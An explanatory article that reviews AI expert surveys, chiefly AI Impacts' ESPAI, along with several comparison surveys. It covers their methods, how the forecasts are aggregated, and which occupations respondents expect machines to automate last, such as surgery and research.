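# Which occupations surveyed experts expect AI to automate last, and why

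## What the surveys ask and how answers become forecasts

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey that asks researchers who publish at leading artificial intelligence venues when machines will reach various levels of ability. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results. Respondents estimate when the work of truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers will be automated. They also name a job that they expect to be among the last that machines master, and estimate when machines could do every job. In each of the first three waves, the date for every job was more than sixty years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task, although the two events look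 almost the same.

### Who answers

AI Impacts chooses experts by whether they recently published at selected venues, not by reputation. For the 2023 wave, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from work published the year before at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 addresses remained after bounces. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 wave had a narrower base, a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 17% of them took part.

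A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology cites a closer comparison, another large survey of AI researchers with similar recruiting, which had a 4% response rate.

A more important question is whether the 85% who did not respond would have answered differently. The organisers tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. They offered everyone $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. They also sent at least four reminders and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. They then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were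 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate.

Most of these traits had no statistically significant link to the dates people gave, but region did. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond (84% of the base rate). A perfectly representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier average date. The choice of venues also mattered little. Respondents from the two original conferences differed from those from the four added venues by about a quarter of a year on the date for all tasks and by about six years on the date for all occupations.

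About 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Respondents most often skipped the question about when machines could replace AI researchers like themselves, though 90.3% of those who saw it still answered.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level machines would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as reassurance that the sample is not full of people with a cause, which seems right. It also means most of the forecasts are quick guesses, made in a survey that took an estimated median of 16 minutes. The respondents know how AI is built but may know very little about surgery or retail work.

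### What respondents read

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contains the exact wording of the full 2022 questionnaire, and the 2023 survey repeated nearly all of it.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. In other words, whatever the occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task" at a lower cost and to a higher standard than people manage.

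These conditions are hard to meet. If a robot does nine tenths of an operation under a surgeon's direction, surgery is not fully automatable, because the robot is not unaided. Surgery also doesn't qualify if a machine can operate flawlessly but costs ten times as much as a surgeon.

Two instructions, included in both the HLMI question and the questions about jobs, exclude some obstacles to automation. Respondents should ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member, the questionnaire's example. They should also "think feasibility, not adoption". Truck driving would therefore count as fully automatable if machines could do it more cheaply and more safely than people, even if every government banned them from the roads. Whether respondents managed to think this way is disputed.

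The HLMI and FAOL questions are worded slightly differently. Only the HLMI question is preceded by an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents also give the probability of HLMI "existing", whereas FAOL requires only that suitable machines could be built. Taken literally, FAOL is therefore the easier condition to meet.

### Two routes through the questionnaire

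No respondent dated both events. The survey software sent each person at random down one of two routes.

On the first route, the 2022 questionnaire began, right after the welcome page, with the definition of HLMI and a question about when it would arrive. In 2023 this route produced 1,714 usable answers.

On the second, longer route, respondents read the definition of a fully automatable occupation and then estimated when four jobs would become fully automatable, in a fixed order: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next, they wrote in an existing occupation that they thought likely to be among the last to become fully automatable, and estimated when that would happen. The write-in question included a reminder to consider feasibility, not adoption. Finally, they read the definition of FAOL and estimated when it would occur. In 2023, 774 people gave usable answers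 to the FAOL question, fewer than half as many as on the HLMI route.

So everyone who forecast the automation of all jobs had just spent several minutes answering questions about particular jobs, including one chosen for being hard to automate. In 2022, the HLMI question had no similar lead-in. AI Impacts also asks about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, assembling LEGO or writing a high-school history essay, but those questions came in the fifth of seven blocks, long after respondents had forecast when HLMI or FAOL would arrive.

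The 2023 survey had 39 narrow tasks. Each respondent received four, and each task collected around 250 estimates, which implies roughly 2,400 respondents. That is most of the sample and far more than the HLMI route alone could supply, so the narrow tasks did not belong to that route either. The bar for these tasks was also different. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could make a system do it in less than a year, even if the machine cost more than a person.

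According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a summary of the next wave, the organisers made some changes to the order and flow of questions that year. The questions on the jobs route still covered four occupations, then the write-in occupation, then FAOL.

### Two ways of asking for a date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for every milestone. The software randomly assigned half of the respondents to each of two answer formats.

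In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until the event becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that the event will have happened by each of three future dates. These dates are 10, 20 and 50 years ahead for occupations and FAOL, and 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI. The 40 was a mistake in the first survey, and the organisers have kept it so that the waves remain comparable. Each person stays with one framing throughout, to limit confusion.

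Respondents give systematically later forecasts for HLMI, FAOL and single occupations under the fixed-years framing than under the other format, although in principle both measure the same belief. AI Impacts pools answers from both formats in its published dates.

### From three answers to a forecast

Before turning answers into forecasts, Grace and colleagues dropped those in which the probability fell as the years went on, since the chance that something has happened by a given year cannot be lower for a later year. In 2023 this removed 555 of 17,793 answers, from 206 people. When someone had entered a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, they converted it. They changed "never" to 100,000,000 years.

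Then each set of three pairs becomes a curve. Take an invented respondent in 2023 who expects HLMI with 10% probability in 8 years, 50% in 25 years and 90% in 60 years, which means 2031, 2048 and 2083. To get a probability for every other year, the analysts fit a gamma distribution. Its cumulative curve starts at zero, climbs, and levels off towards 100%, often with a long slow stretch at the end. Two numbers determine it, a shape k and a scale θ, the latter in years. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

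F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability come to 1. The software searches for the k and θ that make the sum of squared misses as small as possible. For the invented respondent that sum is

(0.10 − F(8))² + (0.50 − F(25))² + (0.90 − F(60))².

The best fit has k of about 1.94 and θ of about 15.6 years. This curve gives 10.4% at 8 years, 49.6% at 25 and 90.4% at 60. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a curve with two parameters can match only two of three points exactly, so this one comes close to the points without passing through them. For some real respondents, the miss is much larger. If the same person had been given the fixed-years framing and been perfectly consistent, they would have answered about 15%, 39% and 74% for 10, 20 and 40 years, and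 the fit would have returned the same curve.

The last step is to average the respondents' probabilities for each year. If the invented respondent's probability for 2048 is about 50% and two others' are 5% and 80%, the average for that year is about 45%. The averages for all years, taken across every respondent, form the aggregate forecast, a single curve for the whole group. The published "50% date" is the year in which that curve reaches 50%.

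The analysts average probabilities rather than years, because a few people who answer "never" would dominate an average of years. In Adamczewski's tables, the median number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 among respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing, while the mean was about 784,000. In an average of probabilities, a person who says "never" adds roughly zero to every year's total, so their effect on the result is limited.

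The drawback is that the 50% date depends on the whole spread of opinion, including how many people give the event almost no chance, so it is not the date a typical respondent wrote down. It can also lie well beyond any date in the questions. If a fixed-years respondent gives FAOL less than a 50% chance within 50 years, only the shape of the fitted curve determines when that person's forecast reaches 50%.

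### The gap

In the 2023 aggregate forecast, HLMI reaches 50% in 2047 and FAOL reaches 50% in 2116. This 69-year difference is the HLMI–FAOL gap for that wave. The gap was more than seventy years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. At the 10% level, the 2023 gap is only ten years, with HLMI in 2027 and FAOL in 2037. Chance differences between the two groups of respondents are a poor explanation for the gap, since the software assigned people at random and the gap has appeared in every wave. The order of the dates is also odd. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large task, and the FAOL definition even refers to an occupation as "the task". If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left, so FAOL ought to arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues list some differences between the questions that might matter, but they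 write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts."

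## The order in which AI researchers expect occupations to be automated

In each of the first three waves, AI researchers expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become fully automatable first, surgeons about two decades or more later, and AI researchers after surgeons. The automation of all occupations came last in the aggregate forecasts. The table shows when each milestone reaches a 50% chance.

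| Milestone | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2023 | Aggregate, 2016 | Aggregate, 2022 | Aggregate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | – | 2027 | after 2027 | about 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 years | – | 2031 | after 2031 | 2031–2035 |
| Surgeon | 30 years | – | 2053 | after 2053 | after 2053 |
| AI researcher | 50 years | – | after surgeon | after surgeon | after surgeon |
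| Write-in occupation | 100 years | – | – | – | – |
| HLMI | 40 years | 20 years | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 90 years | 70 years | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The medians and the aggregate dates are not directly comparable. The medians are raw answers from the fixed-probabilities framing alone, while the aggregate dates also include the fixed-years respondents, which is one reason they are later. For FAOL, for example, the 2016 median gives 2106 and the aggregate gives 2138.

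The 2016 medians come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The 2016 aggregate dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a paper on that survey by Grace and four co-authors. For 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues print the dates for HLMI and FAOL but show the four occupations only as points on charts. The table therefore gives bounds for the occupations, inferred from the order of milestones on those charts and the paper's remarks about which dates moved earlier or later. For instance, truck driver falls between two tasks that respondents expected in 12 years, so its date in the 2023 survey must be about 2035.

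Small differences between dates mean little. Grace and colleagues give the FAOL date from the 2016 survey as 2138 in a table and 2136 in their text. AI Impacts first reported the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, then as 2060 after minor changes to the code and data cleaning. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 answers, he got 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116.

AI Impacts has also published the results of the 2024 wave.

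### The ranking is firmer than the dates

The order of the occupations by 2016 median is almost the same at every level of probability. The median time to a 10% chance of automation was 5 years for both truck drivers and retail salespeople, 10 for surgeons, 25 for AI researchers and 50 for the write-in occupation. For a 90% chance, it was 20 years for truck drivers and retail salespeople, 50 for surgeons, 100 for AI researchers and 200 for the write-in occupation.

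Respondents in the fixed-years framing produced the same ranking. Asked in 2016 about the next 50 years, they gave these median probabilities:

- truck driver, 95%
- retail salesperson, 91.5%
- surgeon, 50%
- AI researcher, 10%
- write-in occupation, 3.5%
- all occupations, 3%

The dates behind this shared ranking differ widely between the two question framings. Surgery reaches a 50% chance of automation after 30 years in one framing and after 50 in the other. The gap is wider for AI research. The median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do the job within 50 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, but only a 10% chance in the fixed-years framing. The surveys are therefore a much better guide to which jobs researchers expect to be automated late than to when they expect it to happen.

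The retail answers suggest that question order did not produce the ranking. The questionnaire asked about surgeons before retail salespeople, yet respondents gave retail a much earlier date. Question order may still have made the date for AI researcher somewhat later, because the questionnaire asked about it last of the four, and people who start with an easy case might simply write a larger number each time.

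In the 2016 medians, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) falls between surgeon and AI researcher, although AI research is presumably one of the tasks that HLMI covers. The median for the write-in occupation is 100 years and the median for full automation of labor (FAOL) is 90, although no single job can take longer to automate than all jobs together.

### Near jobs slipped and distant events came closer

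Grace and colleagues report that the expected automation dates for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in the 2016 survey, while the date for AI researchers was earlier.

The forecast date slipped most clearly for truck driving. In 2016 the aggregate forecast put its automation 11 years away, and in 2023 it was still about 12 years away. The date for retail also slipped, from 2031 to about 2035 at the latest, which is less than the seven years between the surveys. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance of automating retail work within 20 years was 60% in 2016. It was 50% in 2023, according to Adamczewski's breakdown of the raw answers, even though the 20 years then ended in 2043 instead of 2036.

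Grace and colleagues also compare forecasts for 18 narrow tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later. One that moved earlier was writing a bestselling book. In 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* put the bestseller at 2049 and surgery at 2053. In 2023, respondents gave AI at least even odds of writing a bestseller within ten years, while the forecast for surgery had moved beyond 2053.

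Meanwhile, forecasts for the most general milestones moved earlier. The median answer fell from 40 years to 20 for HLMI and from 90 years to 70 for FAOL. Among fixed-years respondents, the median chance of FAOL within 50 years rose from 3% to 10%, and the median chance of HLMI within 20 years rose from 10% to 30%.

Researchers may have become more impressed by machines that write and reason, and less confident about machines that drive or perform surgery. AI research is nearly all writing, reasoning and coding, while trucking and surgery depend on acting safely in the physical world. This explanation fits retail less well, since much of the job is conversation. The surveys included no question about why people chose their dates, so this is a guess.

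Retail and trucking also seem to have changed places. In 2016, truck driving was expected to be automated four years before retail sales, but the 2023 chart puts retail sales just before truck driving. The 2023 gap is too small to support a strong conclusion, though the shifts between 2022 and 2023 also moved retail earlier relative to trucking.

### The jump between 2022 and 2023

The largest change in forecasts for a named occupation came between the 2022 survey, which closed in early August 2022, and the 2023 survey, which opened in October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

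Grace and colleagues tested whether forecasts had really shifted by comparing trimmed means of the answers given in the fixed-probabilities framing. A trimmed mean is the average after dropping a set share of the highest and lowest answers. The next table shows how much the expected wait for a 50% chance shortened.

| Milestone | Wait shortened by (years) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
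| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Write-in occupation | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The expected time to automation fell by about 22 years for AI researchers and 6 for surgeons, narrowing the gap between them by about 16 years. AI researcher still came later in the 2023 aggregate.

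The most distant milestones shifted the most, partly because a date 80 years away has more room to move than one 10 years away. But distance can't explain the whole pattern, because proving publishable theorems was also forecast to be more than two decades off, and the expected wait for it did not change (−0.1 years, with an interval from −7.4 to 7.2). Respondents brought forward the dates for their own job in particular, or at least for jobs like it, but not for every kind of difficult intellectual work.

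Grace and colleagues write that respondents gave earlier dates for all four occupations in 2023 than in 2022. For truck driver, this is hard to reconcile with the test, because an unchanged wait would make the 2023 date a year later than the 2022 date. Opinion about trucking probably hardly changed.

Including more venues in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the jump. Forecasts from respondents in the original and added venues differed by less than half a year for each of the four occupations. For AI researcher, the difference was 0.4 years, compared with a shift of 22 years.

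The small sample is a more serious worry. Only 202 people gave usable answers to the FAOL question in 2022, and about half of them would have been in the fixed-probabilities framing, so the baseline for the jobs questions is probably about a hundred people. The intervals are wide as a result, and the true shift for AI researcher could be anywhere from 9 to 35 years.

The instability of the FAOL forecast is another reason for caution. Its 50% date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. The 10% date moved from 2036 to 2050, then back to 2037. Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys, cites this volatility in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* as evidence that the survey does not measure FAOL very well. Opinion on the question may never have been very settled. The same doubt applies to the forecasts for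 AI researcher and the write-in occupation, which also depend on guesses about the distant future.

### Late jobs and late tasks

Respondents expected most of the survey's 39 narrow tasks to become feasible within ten years. In 2023 there were six exceptions, which Grace and colleagues list with the expected wait for each:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world, 12 years
- replicating a machine learning paper, 12 years
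- installing the electrical wiring in a new house, 17 years
- carrying out a machine learning study and writing it up, 19 years
- proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, 22 years
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years

Heninger notes that surgeon and AI researcher came later than all of them. The Millennium Prize problems had resisted mathematicians for decades, yet respondents expected a machine to solve one of them, or something comparable, before machines could do a surgeon's job.

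The comparison between tasks and jobs is uneven because machines must do a job more cheaply than people for it to count as automated, but a task has no such requirement. A robot that could wire a house for a million dollars would count as automating the task but not the electrician's job. Some of the gap between the forecasts for late tasks and late jobs must come from this difference in definitions.

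AI research allows the closest comparison between a job and its tasks, since the survey asked about both the job and a task near its core. In the paper-writing task, a machine receives a one-sentence research question and must run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference, with no further human input. The aggregate forecast in 2023 was that machines could do this by 2042. The forecast for the job of AI researcher was later than that for surgeon, so after 2053. Respondents therefore expected machines to be able to do the paper-writing task more than a decade before they could replace AI researchers.

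Cost might explain the decade between the paper and the job. The task also leaves out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which problems are worth a year's work, noticing when a result is wrong, and supervising other people. Someone who thinks these are the hard parts could reasonably give the job a much later date than the paper.

Only one of the six late tasks, house wiring, is mainly physical. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able, within ten years, to fold laundry, assemble LEGO and beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. They expected automation to come late for manual work that is long, varied and done in an unfamiliar place, such as house wiring and surgery.

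### The jobs respondents named themselves

AI Impacts chose the four named occupations, so their ranking cannot show which job researchers would pick as last. AI Impacts (2022) addressed this more directly by asking respondents to write in "an existing human occupation", which excludes jobs people might later invent to work alongside machines.

Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into the job families of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. These are the five largest groups, with examples of jobs that O*NET places in each:

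- Computer and Mathematical, 91 answers (software developers, mathematicians, computer scientists)
- Life, Physical, and Social Science, 77 answers (biologists, physicists, economists)
- Healthcare Practitioners and Technical, 56 answers (surgeons, physicians, nurses)
- Management, 49 answers (chief executives, for instance)
- Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media, 39 answers (writers, actors, athletes)

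The published counts are broken down only by occupational family, so they do not show how many of the 56 healthcare answers were "surgeon" and how many were "nurse".

The two largest groups contain most research jobs, and together they account for 168 of the 312 answers in the top five. Many AI researchers therefore believe that research of some kind will be among the last work to be automated. Jobs in construction, repair and personal care belong to other groups, none of which received more than 39 answers. Most respondents' answers don't match the popular idea that plumbers and carers will be automated after professionals.

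The counts may be skewed for two reasons. Respondents had estimated dates for surgeons and AI researchers just before the write-in question, and the families that contain those two jobs rank third and first. Some people may have repeated one of those jobs, or named a similar one, because it was fresh in their minds. Respondents were also judging their own profession. AI researchers know best which parts of AI research resist automation, but people in most jobs can list the subtleties of their own work and miss those of other people's, so a survey of electricians might have produced a different list.

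Audiences want to watch people, so a footballer or a stage actor arguably has exactly the kind of human advantage that the questionnaire told respondents to ignore. If many of the 39 arts and sports answers were about athletes and performers, those respondents were probably not following the instruction. Some of the answers may have been about novelists or film directors, for whom the point is weaker.

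No single group of occupations dominates the answers. The top five families account for 312 answers, and 774 people went on to give usable answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). If all 774 had named a job, the top five families would cover only about 40% of them. Researchers agree much less about which jobs will take very long to automate than about whether such jobs exist.

This also affects the dates for the write-in occupation, because each date refers to a different job. The 32-year drop between 2022 and 2023 could mean that people had come to expect the hardest jobs to be automated sooner, that they had picked different jobs, or both.

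### Disagreement and region

Respondents disagreed widely about when each job would be automated, even jobs considered easy to automate, and the averages don't show this. Adamczewski illustrates the disagreement with the 2023 answers about retail salespeople. Among respondents who gave a probability of automation by 2043, the middle half ranged from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% ranged from 10% to 98%. The answer format added to the spread. About 85% of those asked for a number of years expected the chance of automation to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner, while only about half of those asked for a probability put the chance by 2043 at 50% or more.

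Adamczewski also found that, for all four occupations, the average probability is higher than the median in the early years because a minority expect automation soon. It is lower in the later years because a minority still doubt that machines will be able to do the job. The published dates for single jobs combine these groups' views, and few respondents may hold the view that the aggregate suggests.

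Researchers do not seem fully aware of how much they differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people in 2023 how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "Not much" and only 10% answered "A lot".

In all three waves, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with a first degree from North America. In 2016, AI Impacts found an aggregate forecast of 30 years (2046) for people who had studied in Asia and 74 years (2090) for people who had studied in North America.

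In 2023 the Asian group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other regions combined, while the 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America alone, so the two figures do not show that the divide shrank. Of the 2023 respondents, 624 had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. Because nearly four in ten were in the Asian group, the aggregate date for HLMI depends noticeably on the regional mix of respondents.

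Grace and colleagues report the regional difference for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but not for individual occupations. It is therefore unclear whether researchers educated in Asia expect every job to be automated sooner but in the same order as other researchers do, or whether they expect a different order.

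## Whether other expert surveys agree

Researchers outside AI Impacts have asked experts to sort jobs into safe and unsafe, to estimate when machines could do most jobs, or to predict which jobs will employ more people. Their results broadly support ESPAI's finding that routine work will be automated early, but agree less with its findings on what will be automated last. Economists expect care work to hold up best, whereas ESPAI respondents most often named research and computing jobs.

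### Seventy occupations sorted by hand

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation within two decades. The estimate came from a machine learning model trained on human judgements. At a workshop in Oxford, a small group of economists and machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as at risk or not, choosing only occupations they felt confident about. They labelled 37 as at risk. The model then extended the labels to 702 occupations.

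Frey and Osborne named three barriers to automation: complex perception or manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. ESPAI respondents expected surgery, which depends on skilled hands, and AI research, which depends on new ideas, to be automated late. Social intelligence fits their answers less well. They expected retail sales, which is partly a social job, to be automated early, and personal care was not among the five job families they named most often as last. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) describe how robotics and language models have since narrowed the three barriers.

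In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked much larger groups whether each of the same 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. He surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers, and readers of an article on The Conversation, a news site written by academics.

On average, robotics experts called 29.0 of the 70 occupations at risk, AI experts 31.1, and the 473 readers in this part of the analysis 36.5. The difference between the two expert groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but each group differed significantly from the readers (p < 0.0001).

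The readers' median was 37, the same number as in the workshop's labels. This match is weaker support for the labels than it looks, because readers had just read about Frey and Osborne's report when they answered. The article that led them to the survey described an AI program beating top poker players and then introduced the report.

Members of each group also disagreed a lot with one another, even though the occupations were supposed to be clear cases. The standard deviation among AI experts was about 11 occupations, so one expert could easily call 20 jobs at risk and another 42.

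Walsh published only totals, not results for individual jobs. The average AI expert considered about 39 of the 70 occupations safe and the average reader 33 or 34, but the totals don't show which jobs both groups called safe. The survey also asked a yes-or-no question about the next twenty years, so a job that someone expects to last 25 years gets the same answer as one they expect to last 200. It therefore gives little evidence about which jobs will be automated last, and mainly shows that experts in 2017 thought more jobs would survive the next two decades than the public did.

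### Asking about most jobs instead of all of them

If a few occupations are much harder to automate than the rest, experts should give a far earlier date for most jobs than for all of them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) provides a date for most jobs. Its survey, run in 2012 and 2013, asked when a machine might exist that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Like ESPAI, the paper calls this high-level machine intelligence, but its definition is much less demanding. A machine could meet it without being able to do surgery or AI research at all, and without being cheaper than a person.

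Of 549 people invited, 170 responded. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040. For a 90% chance, the median was 2075, excluding 28 people who answered "never".

The 170 respondents came from four quite different groups. The largest, with 72 responses, was people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members were already committed to building such machines. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040. The median was 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and a group of the most-cited AI authors.

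Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to define "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. The second reading is easier to satisfy if a few very common jobs, such as selling and driving, are also easy to automate. Either reading could be satisfied without automating the jobs that are hardest to automate.

Walsh put the same question to his respondents in early 2017. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among readers. People who expected such machines later also tended to call fewer of the 70 occupations at risk, so the two sets of answers are at least consistent. The experts' medians for a 90% chance, 2109 and 2118, are less reliable because the last year on the list of options was 2100, and the figures depend on how Walsh converted "after 2100" into a date.

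ESPAI respondents, surveyed a year earlier, gave a median of 40 years, or 2056, for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That condition is much stricter than the one behind the 2061 estimate, yet it did not produce a later date. Respondents to both surveys may have been thinking of machines that roughly match people in general, without thinking hard about which jobs would be left over.

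The comparison is rough because the samples differ. With identical wording, Walsh's AI experts gave a date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents overall, and 11 years later than the most-cited authors among them. Differences that large could easily mask a moderate effect of wording. They would be much less likely to mask an effect of fifty years, the gap between ESPAI's 2016 medians for all tasks and for all occupations.

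A 2018 survey gives some support to the idea that the last part of automation is slow. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee questioned people attending three AI conferences and reported the results in *Forecasting Extreme Labor Displacement* (2020). The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and that this would rise to 60% in ten years. The median forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of automating 90% of tasks was 25 years away, and for 99% of tasks it was 50 years away.

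Respondents expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. Only the percentage changes between the questions, so this is cleaner evidence than a comparison between surveys. But the questions were about tasks in general, not about which tasks or occupations would make up the last 1%.

The most recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. More than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers answer its questions about once a month. About 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public also answer. Panellists give written reasons for their answers.

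In the eighth survey wave, conducted in April and May 2026, panellists forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

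The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecasts imply even odds by roughly 2057.

This forecast covers every occupation of a certain kind, yet it still falls around the middle of the century. ESPAI's 2023 median for all occupations was 70 years, or 2093. Evidently, asking about "every occupation" doesn't necessarily push experts' answers towards 2100. But LEAP's definition excludes much of the work that might be hard to automate. It leaves out surgeons, electricians and everyone else whose work is mainly physical, and it allows for failure at a tenth of the tasks in each remaining job, which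 could be the hardest tenth. LEAP's panellists also had almost three more years of AI progress to consider than ESPAI's respondents.

The table sets these median dates for a 50% chance side by side.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Walsh, AI experts, 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
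| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| ESPAI, 2016 and 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2056 and 2043 |
| ESPAI, 2016 and 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2106 and 2093 |

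ESPAI's dates for when all occupations could be automated are outliers among the surveys in the table. None of the other surveys asked when a particular occupation could be automated, so they can't be used to check ESPAI's order of jobs.

### Which jobs economists expect to grow

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did ask for a ranking of occupations, but by expected change in employment. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, compared with about 16 minutes for ESPAI, so the answers are much more considered, but they come from far fewer experts.

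Each participant ranked 10 of 43 broad occupation groups by expected percentage change in employment between 2025 and 2030, and marked which would grow and which would shrink. Economists were most optimistic about personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and the armed forces. They expected declines for clerks, assemblers and stationary machine operators. Most economists expected blue-collar groups in general to shrink, while opinion on white-collar groups was more evenly split or positive.

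Only about 16 economists ranked each group, so the order of individual groups is uncertain. Still, health work is near the top here and was also among the jobs that the AI researchers surveyed in ESPAI most often named as the last machines will master. The two surveys differ on care work, which the economists expect to grow but few of the AI researchers named.

Both could be right, because an ageing population needs more carers even if machines take over part of the job, and an occupation can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between economists' forecasts for an occupation and a standard measure of how much language models could speed up its tasks, so the ranking is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do.

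The longer-term forecasts of labor force shares follow the same pattern. The median economist expected the share in care and service work to rise from about 46% in 2025 to 52.5% in 2050, the share in skilled trades and industrial work to fall from about 13% to 11%, and the white-collar share to grow slightly, from 20.4% to 22%.

Participants then repeated some forecasts assuming rapid AI progress, with machines surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. A machine's ability counted only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person's. Economists on average gave this scenario a 14% probability. If it came true, they expected care and service work to reach 57.1% of the labor force by 2050 and blue-collar work to drop to 8%. People from AI companies and policy institutes were less confident that care work would hold up, putting care and service work at 49.8%, and the public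 put it at 42%.

The economists ranked occupation groups for 2030 in nearly the same order when they assumed rapid progress, but they did expect labor force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. That would still leave more than half of American adults working or looking for work two decades after machines had surpassed people at most tasks. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as a reason such machines might add only modestly to economic growth. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity.

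This is the clearest evidence from any of these surveys that experts can expect machines to be able to do most work and still expect people to keep doing much of it. ESPAI's respondents were told to consider only what machines will be able to do, so a survey about employment, like this one, cannot be used to check the dates they predicted.

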